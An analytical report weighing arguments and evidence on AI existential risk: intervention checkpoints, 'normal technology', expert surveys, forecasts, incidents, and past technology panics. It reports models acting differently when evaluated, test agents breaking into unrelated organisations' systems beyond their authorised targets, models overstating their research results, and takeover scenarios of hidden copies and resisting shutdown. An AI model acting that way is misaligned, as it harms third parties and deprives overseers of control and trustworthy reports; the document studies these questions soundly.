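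A better test is to look at people who gain nothing from the warning or lose by it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He still held OpenAI shares, which a slowdown could make less valuable. Zvi later noted in *AI #195* that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity.

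Coxon has given reason to doubt what he says about his campaign. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* describes an investigation by the news site Pirate Wires, which found that a communications firm had worked with him on media appearances, though he had told a Fox News interviewer that no third party was involved. This discrepancy is not evidence about AI, and Pirate Wires did not challenge his claims about the risk. The firm's clients have included both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone, and Timnit Gebru, who regards talk of extinction as a diversion.

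Marcus rejects Coxon's prediction but accepts that at least some of these companies sincerely believe it. Sincere people can be wrong, though, and he sees less reason to trust AI researchers on matters outside their speciality. He also estimates that campaigners against AI doom have raised close to a billion dollars, so people outside the companies can have a stake.

Some of the sceptics also have a financial interest. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, both argued against a broad slowdown. Ignoring everyone with a financial interest would leave very few people on either side. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) argue in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that AI bosses' calls to slow down may be self-serving and that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic. Both can be true, so we still need to examine the reasons for the fear, whoever gives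 them.

### Will people step in?

The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues turn this kind of thinking into what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:

- Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it reach weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off.
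- At each of these checkpoints, people have an opportunity to intervene.
- Therefore people can prevent the disaster.

In one version, Blake Richards and three co-authors add that an AI would want to keep us alive because it would depend on us for electricity and chips.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that any checkpoint after the superintelligence exists comes too late, because the machine could earn money by trading, hide copies of itself on other networks and hack into weapons systems that nobody gave it access to. Much of this reply assumes the machine's superior abilities. A program that copies itself to a thousand computers still needs someone to run the power stations. But Richards's point gives such a machine a reason to wait, not to be friendly, and it would need us less as people automated more of the economy.

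Their reply is stronger on the decision to build the machine. To prevent the danger at that stage, people have to recognise that a system is dangerous and agree not to build it. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. Dangerous systems may also be getting harder to recognise, since models, according to Coxon, now detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their answers.

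The argument also shows only that people can prevent the disaster, not that they will. People often use a checkpoint because they fear what would happen if they continued, so anyone who relies on humanity to stop in time is relying partly on the warnings that create that fear.

Swoboda and colleagues also reconstruct an Argument from Human Frailty, according to which AI threatens our existence only in combination with human failings, such as careless design, malice or believing the hype. Its conclusion is that we should work on those failings, which we have other reasons to do, and spend little on takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues reply that several researchers could each act sensibly and still create a danger together. If we call that a human failing too, then every accident with any technology comes from human failings, and the argument doesn't help us decide what to do. In any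 case, the argument is about where to spend money, and the danger could be real even if human failings help cause it.

Another argument about human weakness is that we see minds in machines that have none. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Prospect that people who link consciousness with language become more likely to see consciousness where it doesn't exist. The fear is groundless if it depends on machines having wishes and resentments that we only imagine.

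Some scholars do tie the loss of control to mental qualities such as consciousness or moral feeling. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable proportion made this link. One paper contained the prediction that AI would become aware of its "own mortality".

In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, Spiegel (2024) considers it exaggerated to fear that an armed, self-directed AI could wipe out humanity. She thinks ambiguous terms feed both fears and hopes about AI. One such term is "agent", which computer scientists use for any system that turns what it senses into actions, in pursuit of goals that someone else has set. Philosophers usually reserve the word for a being that can weigh up and choose its own goals.

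The takeover argument, however, requires only an agent in the computer scientists' sense. A chess program protects its king without wanting to live, because losing the king would end the game. A program with a task in the real world could likewise resist being switched off, because that would stop it from completing the task. So the objection rebuts the fear that a machine will become conscious and hate us, but not the fear that it will pursue a badly chosen goal too well.

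### Does AI spread too slowly to cause a collapse?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet. They say that AI does good or harm when people use it, and that powerful technologies take decades to come into use, so society will have time to adapt. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods before they gained much from it.

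They expect change to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Epic, an American company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already identified. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious.

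Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the argument holds even if AI learns to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power, such as the time it takes to finish a drug trial, lie outside the system.

The evidence since then supports them on jobs. The original essay described AI's effect on real software engineering as modest. By the 2026 interview, AI was writing most of the code, but Narayanan said the number of software engineers was still growing because people still had to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. Even the critical blog post *AI is not normal technology* says the two are probably closer to right than wrong about how much the labour market will have changed by 2035.

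Critics doubt that slow adoption protects us from catastrophe. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a chatbot on a hugely influential website that called itself "MechaHitler" for hours after an untested update. This shows that a company can be reckless with a chatbot, but not that hospitals or power companies would be. *AI is not normal technology* gives biological weapons as a better counterexample. Someone who uses AI to help make a deadly virus needs to succeed only once, and can do so even if nobody else changes how they work.

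Kapoor and Narayanan accept this point. In May 2026 they wrote in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of adoption. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on making society more resilient. They also say that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, so this part of their reassurance relies on work not yet done.

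Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also describes what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities for the others. If there were a 90% chance that AI will spread like electricity and a 10% chance that it will kill everyone, the median outcome would be that it spreads like electricity. So they could be right about what will probably happen even if Hubinger is right about the odds. Narayanan told Persuasion that existential threats are among the "valid things to worry about".

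### Four versions of the collapse claim

Sudden takeover is only one way AI might bring down a civilisation, so an argument against it doesn't rule out the other ways. Marcus, for example, fairly objects that nobody has properly explained how even a hostile superintelligence would kill every last human, but his objection applies only to extinction.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower loss of human influence. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers, so ordinary people have some influence over both. If AI does the work and the fighting, that influence weakens, even if no AI rebels. This might be an existential catastrophe without being a collapse.

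The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh considers how harms could accumulate. A society might withstand fraud, job losses or failing institutions individually, but together they could weaken it so much that it collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will make one another much worse, and that the combined harm could destroy humanity's long-term potential. For example, if someone released an engineered virus while hackers had shut down the hospitals and fake health advice was flooding the internet, each attack would kill more people than it would alone.

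Bales assumes that no single power dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI pursues its goals without limit. He therefore already grants most of what the sceptics say about takeover. His model doesn't depend on whether the term "AGI" means anything or whether machines have minds. An off switch is little help either, because there may be no moment when anyone would think to use it. The frailty argument, that ordinary human failings are what make AI dangerous, even supports him.

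Slow adoption is a better answer to these three versions, because it gives people time to notice the damage and repair it. Bales also deliberately leaves out AI's benefits, such as better defences against hackers. He wants only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and says he is not describing the most probable future. Someone who stops predicting an AI takeover and argues instead that interacting crises could cause collapse has a claim that is harder to refute, but has no estimate of how likely it is.

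### False, or poorly supported?

To show that the fear is false, a critic has to show that something the disaster requires will not happen. Two of the arguments attempt this. One is that people would reliably recognise a dangerous system and stop it in time, which would prevent a takeover. The other is that AI could do serious harm only through slow adoption, which would rule out a sudden collapse. But nobody has shown that people will stop a dangerous system in time, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that attackers need not wait for slow adoption.

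The arguments about vague concepts, science fiction and marketing show at most that people have poor grounds for the fear. The fear could still be correct, just as a man's brakes may have failed even if his only reason for thinking so is a dream. Researchers have run experiments to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, but even if it does, that would not show that the grounds for the fear are poor.

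Poor grounds for the fears would justify less confidence in them, but not confidence that they are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued since 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Their objection also applies to the expert surveys in the next section, and to very low estimates as much as to Hubinger's 10%.

Bareis and colleagues say these futures can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible. That is true of the futures as a whole, but researchers can test parts of them now. They can measure how often a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being watched, and how many months hospitals take to start using a new model after its release.

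## Expert surveys, forecasts and recorded incidents

Experts who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI mostly agree about what AI can do now. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found this by analysing what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks between 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately identified the reasons behind each opinion, and a third merged their answers. The models labelled each reason as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic opinions about existential risk to find where their reasoning differed.

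Of the root disagreements, 40% were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts and only 19% were about facts, although facts made up 39% of the reasons people gave. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves and says we would get no second chance.

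Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, and the models had to infer some of the reasons behind about three quarters of the opinions. Two people checked the results for thirty speakers. An earlier project, in which opposing experts argued for months, came to a similar conclusion.

The dispute is about forecasts and causal claims, which are easier to check against evidence than values are. People who fear a takeover assume that AI's abilities are growing fast, that AI will be able to improve itself without people, and that AI systems will do things nobody authorised. There is now some evidence on all three assumptions. People who fear a takeover also assume that a far more capable system would resist correction and defeat us, but there is mostly just opinion on that.

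### What AI researchers believe

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which asked thousands of AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey used four versions of the question. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth, so the result doesn't depend on a single wording.

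The survey's results may depend on who answered. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 people invited. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" point of view. AI Impacts replies to worries about bias by noting that 95% of those who began the survey reached the end, but that figure leaves out people who, like Dietterich, never began.

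A newer and larger survey did not use this framing. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Another 4% named the problem of aligning or controlling AI.

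Karanam calls the result a clear corrective to media hype about extinction. It does show that most AI researchers are more worried about other things, but it doesn't contradict the 5% median. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake news at the next election.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed experts to find out why some worry about existential risk from AI and others don't. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9%, or about ten people, were AI safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship that funded the study.

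Respondents fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The split was only partial. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

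Many respondents did not know the basic arguments for the fear. One is "instrumental convergence", the takeover argument's claim that almost any goal gives a machine reason to keep running. Field's detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract instead describes the 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it. Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. However, people may learn such terms because they are already worried, and safety researchers learn them for their jobs. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking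 the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

Field also ran a small experiment in which each person read one of four passages. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the reading had an effect. This counts a little against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. However, one short passage is a poor substitute for knowing a field, and only 87 people reached this stage. The safety researchers had gaps in their knowledge too, and were slightly less familiar with some standard machine-learning concepts.

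We cannot determine the size of the risk from any of these surveys. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction against past outcomes, as a weather forecaster can check whether it rained on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain. Knowing how to train a neural network also may not help much in judging how governments would respond to a dangerous one. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reports that the researchers who ran the 2023 survey said experts' predictions are not a reliable guide to objective truth.

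Half of the researchers who answered in 2023 put the chance at 5% or more, so some people within the field share the fear. But Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is well above that median and does not represent the field as a whole.

### Forecasts of what AI can do

Written predictions whose dates have passed provide a much better test of the belief that AI is improving quickly.

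In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered predictions from 169 people, some of them experts in particular risks and others "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting contests. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checks their predictions on the 38 questions whose answers are now known. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), the superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not cautious about every new technology.

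The clearest case of rapid progress since then is on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The hardest part, Tier 4, includes problems that can take a specialist days. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no model had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), published on the Chinese technology site QbitAI.

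Corrections to the test explain part of that rise. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 in June, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). A model could have solved a faulty problem and still been marked wrong. But even if the best model of July 2025 had been given credit for all 19 problems, it would have scored less than half.

OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. This access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't.

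Forecasters were still underestimating this progress in 2026. In May, traders on the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year at 4%. They may not have expected Epoch to fix the faulty problems, which had kept scores down.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines predictions by 421 people, three quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their short-term forecasts of AI progress show little sign of the exaggeration that might be expected from people who fear AI.

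| What they predicted for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

They were too high on software and public concern, close on mathematics, and far too low on cybersecurity and revenue.

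High scores can still give a false picture of a model's general ability. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, but Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software instead of a special version.

Predictions of when AGI will arrive are less settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, assuming it happens,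 a median date of 2050. Together these figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

Those dates are far later than the ones in many warnings from AI companies. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, had already noted that most of the panel expected much slower progress than laboratory leaders who spoke of imminent superintelligence. But the panel may be underestimating the pace of progress again. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. One model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed.

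Forecasters who follow AI closely also change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, pushed back their forecast dates for AGI during 2025 and then brought them forward in 2026.

Someone who forecasts AI's abilities well may still forecast catastrophe badly. A person who correctly predicts how fast cars will be in ten years may be bad at predicting road deaths, which also depend on seat belts, drivers and the law. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. So the superforecasters' errors about AI benchmarks don't show that they were wrong about extinction, on which nobody has a track record.

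### Can AI improve itself yet?

The takeover argument, in its usual form, depends on both rapid progress and AI that can improve AI without human researchers. Recent results are much less impressive for the second requirement.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method makes a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper, and they could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups, so anyone who relied on those would have overestimated the models' ability. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully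 solve the task.

An earlier study found similar weaknesses. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, and they finished with hours left and more than half of their budget for AI services unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach, but such bias would not easily explain the unused time and money.

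Much of a researcher's work is less inventive than this. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models scored 65% on average. In an earlier, smaller trial, AI failed every task that one of Epoch's researchers gave it.

These results contradict the belief that AI can already do AI research from start to finish, at least for the models tested. They are weak evidence about next year's models, since the best Tier 4 score rose from 13% to nearly 98% in a short time. Research ability might improve more slowly, because a new research idea is harder for a model to check than an answer to a mathematics problem, but nobody knows how much more slowly.

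### Break-ins during tests, and outages that AI did not cause

On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which analyses four cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' computers. According to Anthropic, all four happened during hacking tests that an outside partner had built. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. They were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models, which is normal in such tests.

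In the oldest case, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible to complete. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model tried eight times to leave the exercise and failed. It then looked for another way to finish, found a machine belonging to an unrelated organisation and broke into it. The model apparently mistook the machine for part of the exercise. It considered in only 1% of its recorded reasoning steps that the machine might belong to an outsider.

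Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published nine days earlier, had blamed poor security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. Better-configured tests would therefore not have prevented every case.

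Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no other incident as severe. In the four known cases, it found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. This is reassuring, but the search had limits. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it could miss other kinds of misconduct, and Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that stage flagged. An earlier search had missed the January case. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate.

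The incidents support the belief that today's models can break into real systems without anyone intending them to. They provide little evidence that the models want power or freedom, and the January model's attempts to quit are evidence against a drive to keep running no matter what. The models acted more as if they were pursuing a badly set task. The more careful version of the takeover argument is about this kind of failure, but on a far larger scale.

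Training may reduce this behaviour. After its own agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on one company's own test, but it would mean less if Astra recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently elsewhere.

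Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. Still, the outages made it easy to believe that AI had begun to break things on a much larger scale.

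AI may have contributed indirectly. Organisations have been hurrying to repair security flaws that AI has found, and hurried repairs can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of work. If that is right, the outage resulted from acting on a true belief about AI's abilities, since the flaws were real.

The outages were obvious to millions of people, but Anthropic did not find the January break-in until August. The visibility of a failure is therefore weak evidence of whether AI caused it.

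### Which beliefs hold up

The belief that AI's abilities are growing fast has strong support, and forecasters have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it. Anyone who rejects the fear because they think AI is mostly hype is relying on a false belief. The belief that AI systems sometimes go beyond what people authorised also has good support, although Anthropic's cases came from tests without the usual safeguards.

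Two other beliefs do not fit the evidence. The models tested so far cannot replace human AI researchers, and there is no evidence that an AI attack caused the November outages. Someone who fears collapse because of either belief has made a factual mistake, even if their fear turns out to be justified for another reason.

The beliefs that matter most for judging the risk of extinction remain untested. We don't know whether a system far more capable than today's would resist correction, whether people would notice in time, or whether they could recover from its first serious attack. Researchers can test how current models respond to attempts to switch them off, but they can't safely find out what would happen if a much stronger one tried to overpower people.

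## Historical studies of technology panics

Some critics of the fear point out that earlier generations expected terrible things from radio, comic books and computer clocks, and civilisation survived. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper about psychologists' fear of technology, claims more generally that early worries about a technology turn out to be exaggerated, and then wrong, once most people have adopted it.

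That argument needs an accurate account of the earlier cases, and some of the famous ones did not happen as people remember them.

### The Martian broadcast of 1938

On 30 October 1938 the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, H. G. Wells's novel about an invasion from Mars. Actors playing reporters described Martians landing near Princeton, New Jersey, and advancing on New York with heat rays. The next day, newspapers reported terror across the country. The BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* quotes several headlines, including "Radio Fake Scares Nation".

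In *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that 6 million people heard the 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*, that 1.7 million of them took it for news, and that it frightened or disturbed 1.2 million. Textbooks still cite his book as evidence of a mass panic.

The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow, writing in Slate (2013), argue that the panic was almost too small to measure. On the night of the broadcast, a ratings company telephoned 5,000 households and asked what they were listening to. Only 2% named Welles's play or something like it, and nobody named a news broadcast. Cantril relied on a poll taken six weeks later, which gave an audience more than twice as large as any other measure. He fairly pointed out that this poll reached homes without telephones. But by then newspapers had made the programme famous, and some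 people probably said they had heard it when they hadn't.

If the lower figure is right, 2% of America's 130 million people were listening. Cantril's numbers imply that the play frightened a fifth of its listeners, which would still be about half a million people. The bigger mistake was to treat fright as panic. Time's *Radio*, a review of Cantril's book, described his 1.2 million frightened listeners as people who "ran for the exits", looked down the road for Martians or otherwise behaved oddly.

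Very few people seem to have fled their homes because of the *War of the Worlds* broadcast. A. Brad Schwartz read 1,974 letters sent to Welles, CBS and the federal regulator afterward. Six of the letter writers described fleeing and at least 13 more had been ready to, according to *Fake News and False Memories*, Socolow's review of Schwartz's book in Reason. Schwartz calls the mass panic largely a myth in *America's original fake-news outrage* (2015), an extract from the book published in Salon.

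People who write letters are not a random sample, and someone who had fled might not admit it. But a panic should have left other traces too. Cantril's own researchers asked six New York hospitals, and none had a record of any case caused by the broadcast. Nobody has ever confirmed a death from it. Many worried listeners simply looked outdoors, tried another station or checked the radio listings in a newspaper, according to the US National Archives' Prologue Magazine.

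The newspapers had a motive to exaggerate. Radio had taken much of their advertising during the Depression, and their editorials used the story to argue that broadcasters could not be trusted with news. The researchers were also under pressure. *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) describes a Princeton radio project that had overspent its grant and published little. Its director, Paul Lazarsfeld, hoped that a study of the broadcast would persuade the Rockefeller Foundation to renew the money. His colleague Herta Herzog interviewed frightened listeners in depth, which was a good way to learn what the fright was like but not how common it was.

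The dispute continues. William Hazelgrove's book *Dead Air* (2024) retells the story with people panicking in the streets. The American Conservative praised it for countering misinformation, while the Californian broadcaster KQED found its treatment of the reports of mass hysteria weak.

In the United States the fear did little harm. One listener sued CBS for $50,000 for "nervous shock" and lost, and the networks informally agreed to stop using fictional news flashes. A 1949 version in Ecuador did much more harm. Time reported that people in Quito rushed half-dressed into the streets, then stormed the radio station when they learned the invasion was fiction. The rioters burned it down and killed at least seven people, according to Radiolab's *Could It Happen Again? (And Again?)*. The false belief led to those deaths, since nobody would have been angry without it, but the violence began only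 after the station had told people the truth.

In both countries, listeners were mistaken about Martians rather than about radio. But American newspapers also spread the belief that radio could throw a whole nation into panic, and that belief lasted decades longer than the fear of Martians. This is a reason to check reports of panic, including panic about AI, as carefully as reports of danger.

### Comics, television and video games

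People had worried about radio before Welles's broadcast, mostly for children's sake. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. In 1941 she concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Many parents today would prefer their children to listen to radio plays than use their phones.

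Orben, a psychologist, thinks each new medium sets off the same cycle. The public becomes worried, and politicians take up the cause and ask scientists for an answer. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the previous technology. They ask again whether the new one is addictive or makes children violent, and initially treat all children as though they would react alike. Before they can give a reliable answer, a newer technology arrives and everyone moves on to that. Orben named the cycle after Sisyphus, who was condemned in Greek myth to push a boulder up a hill forever.

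In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. Restrictive laws followed, and publishers adopted a code that made comics much tamer and drove many people out of the business. In 2012 the researcher Carol Tilley reported that Wertham had altered and combined what children told him, so his book did not match his case notes. Teenage aggression remained a problem after comics became tamer, and politicians blamed other things for it.

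The next fear was about television. A US government task force concluded that television violence was a major contributor to violence in the country, although an important earlier study had found that television did not make children more aggressive. In 1989 an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* urged professionals not to play down television's effects merely because the literature lacked "straightforward, statistically validated research". People who follow that advice can go on fearing a technology whatever the studies find.

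Alarm about video games led American companies to introduce age ratings in 1994. California later banned the sale of violent games to children, but the Supreme Court struck the law down in 2011, partly because the studies did not show that games caused violence. In 2020 the American Psychological Association reported a small link between violent games and aggressive behaviour such as yelling and pushing, but said there was too little evidence to blame games for violent crime.

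These alarms ended some people's careers and limited what others could read or watch. Orben is more concerned about wasted research, and about politicians who would rather attack a new technology than deal with inequality or cuts to health care. She doesn't estimate the total harm, and none of the harms she describes comes close to a collapse.

Her account also doesn't show that a fear was false because it faded, though people usually draw that conclusion from it. Evidence didn't calm the public in any of her cases. People simply found something newer to worry about. She quotes the American writer Sidonie Gruenberg, who in 1935 listed the inventions that had frightened parents, including films, the telephone, cheap paperbacks and the motor car. The fear of cars faded as parents got used to them, but cars now kill more than a million people a year.

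### The Year 2000 bug

The Year 2000 bug was a fault that engineers could identify. For decades programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits. A computer that read 00 as 1900 would calculate that someone born in 1960 was minus 60 years old, and might stop her pension or refuse her a loan. Since banks, power companies and airlines all used dates, some people expected much of modern life to stop at midnight on 31 December 1999. A few families stored food and water in case it did.

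The research firm IDC estimated that the world spent about $308 billion on the Year 2000 computer bug. The bug was real and some systems did fail, but New Year's Day was so quiet that many people decided it had been a hoax. A few days earlier, about 10,000 card machines in British shops had stopped working. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not find the error until May. A patch meant to prevent the bug also disrupted American spy satellites for several days.

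In the earlier dam example, people could look for the crack or check similar dams that nobody repaired. The same two kinds of evidence are available here, but they seem to conflict.

The Y2K bug was real. Engineers found the faulty dates in the code and could make a system fail before 2000 by setting its clock forward. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who worked on the problem as a consultant, argued in a 2017 lecture at Gresham College in London that the repairs had prevented serious disruption.

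Many computer systems that nobody had fixed for the Y2K bug kept working. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less on repairs than the United States or Britain and seem to have fared about as well. So did roughly 1.5 million small American businesses that had done nothing. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending was unproductive or misdirected. Many organisations could have waited to see what broke and then fixed it.

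Countries that spent little are hard to compare with those that spent more, because they often depended less on old computers and could use software that American companies had already corrected. A bank with forty-year-old programs could not safely have done as little as a shop with one new computer. The big, old systems probably needed repair, and a good deal of the other work was probably waste, though nobody has established how much.

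The bug was therefore a real danger, but the predictions of general collapse would probably have been wrong even without the repairs, given how well the unprepared countries did. Those countries are a poor guide to the risk of an AI takeover, however. People could correct a wrong date after it appeared, while those who fear a takeover think there might be nobody left to correct the mistake. Engineers could also test for the bug in advance by setting a clock forward, but they can't use that method to see what a superintelligence would do.

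### What a list of panics leaves out

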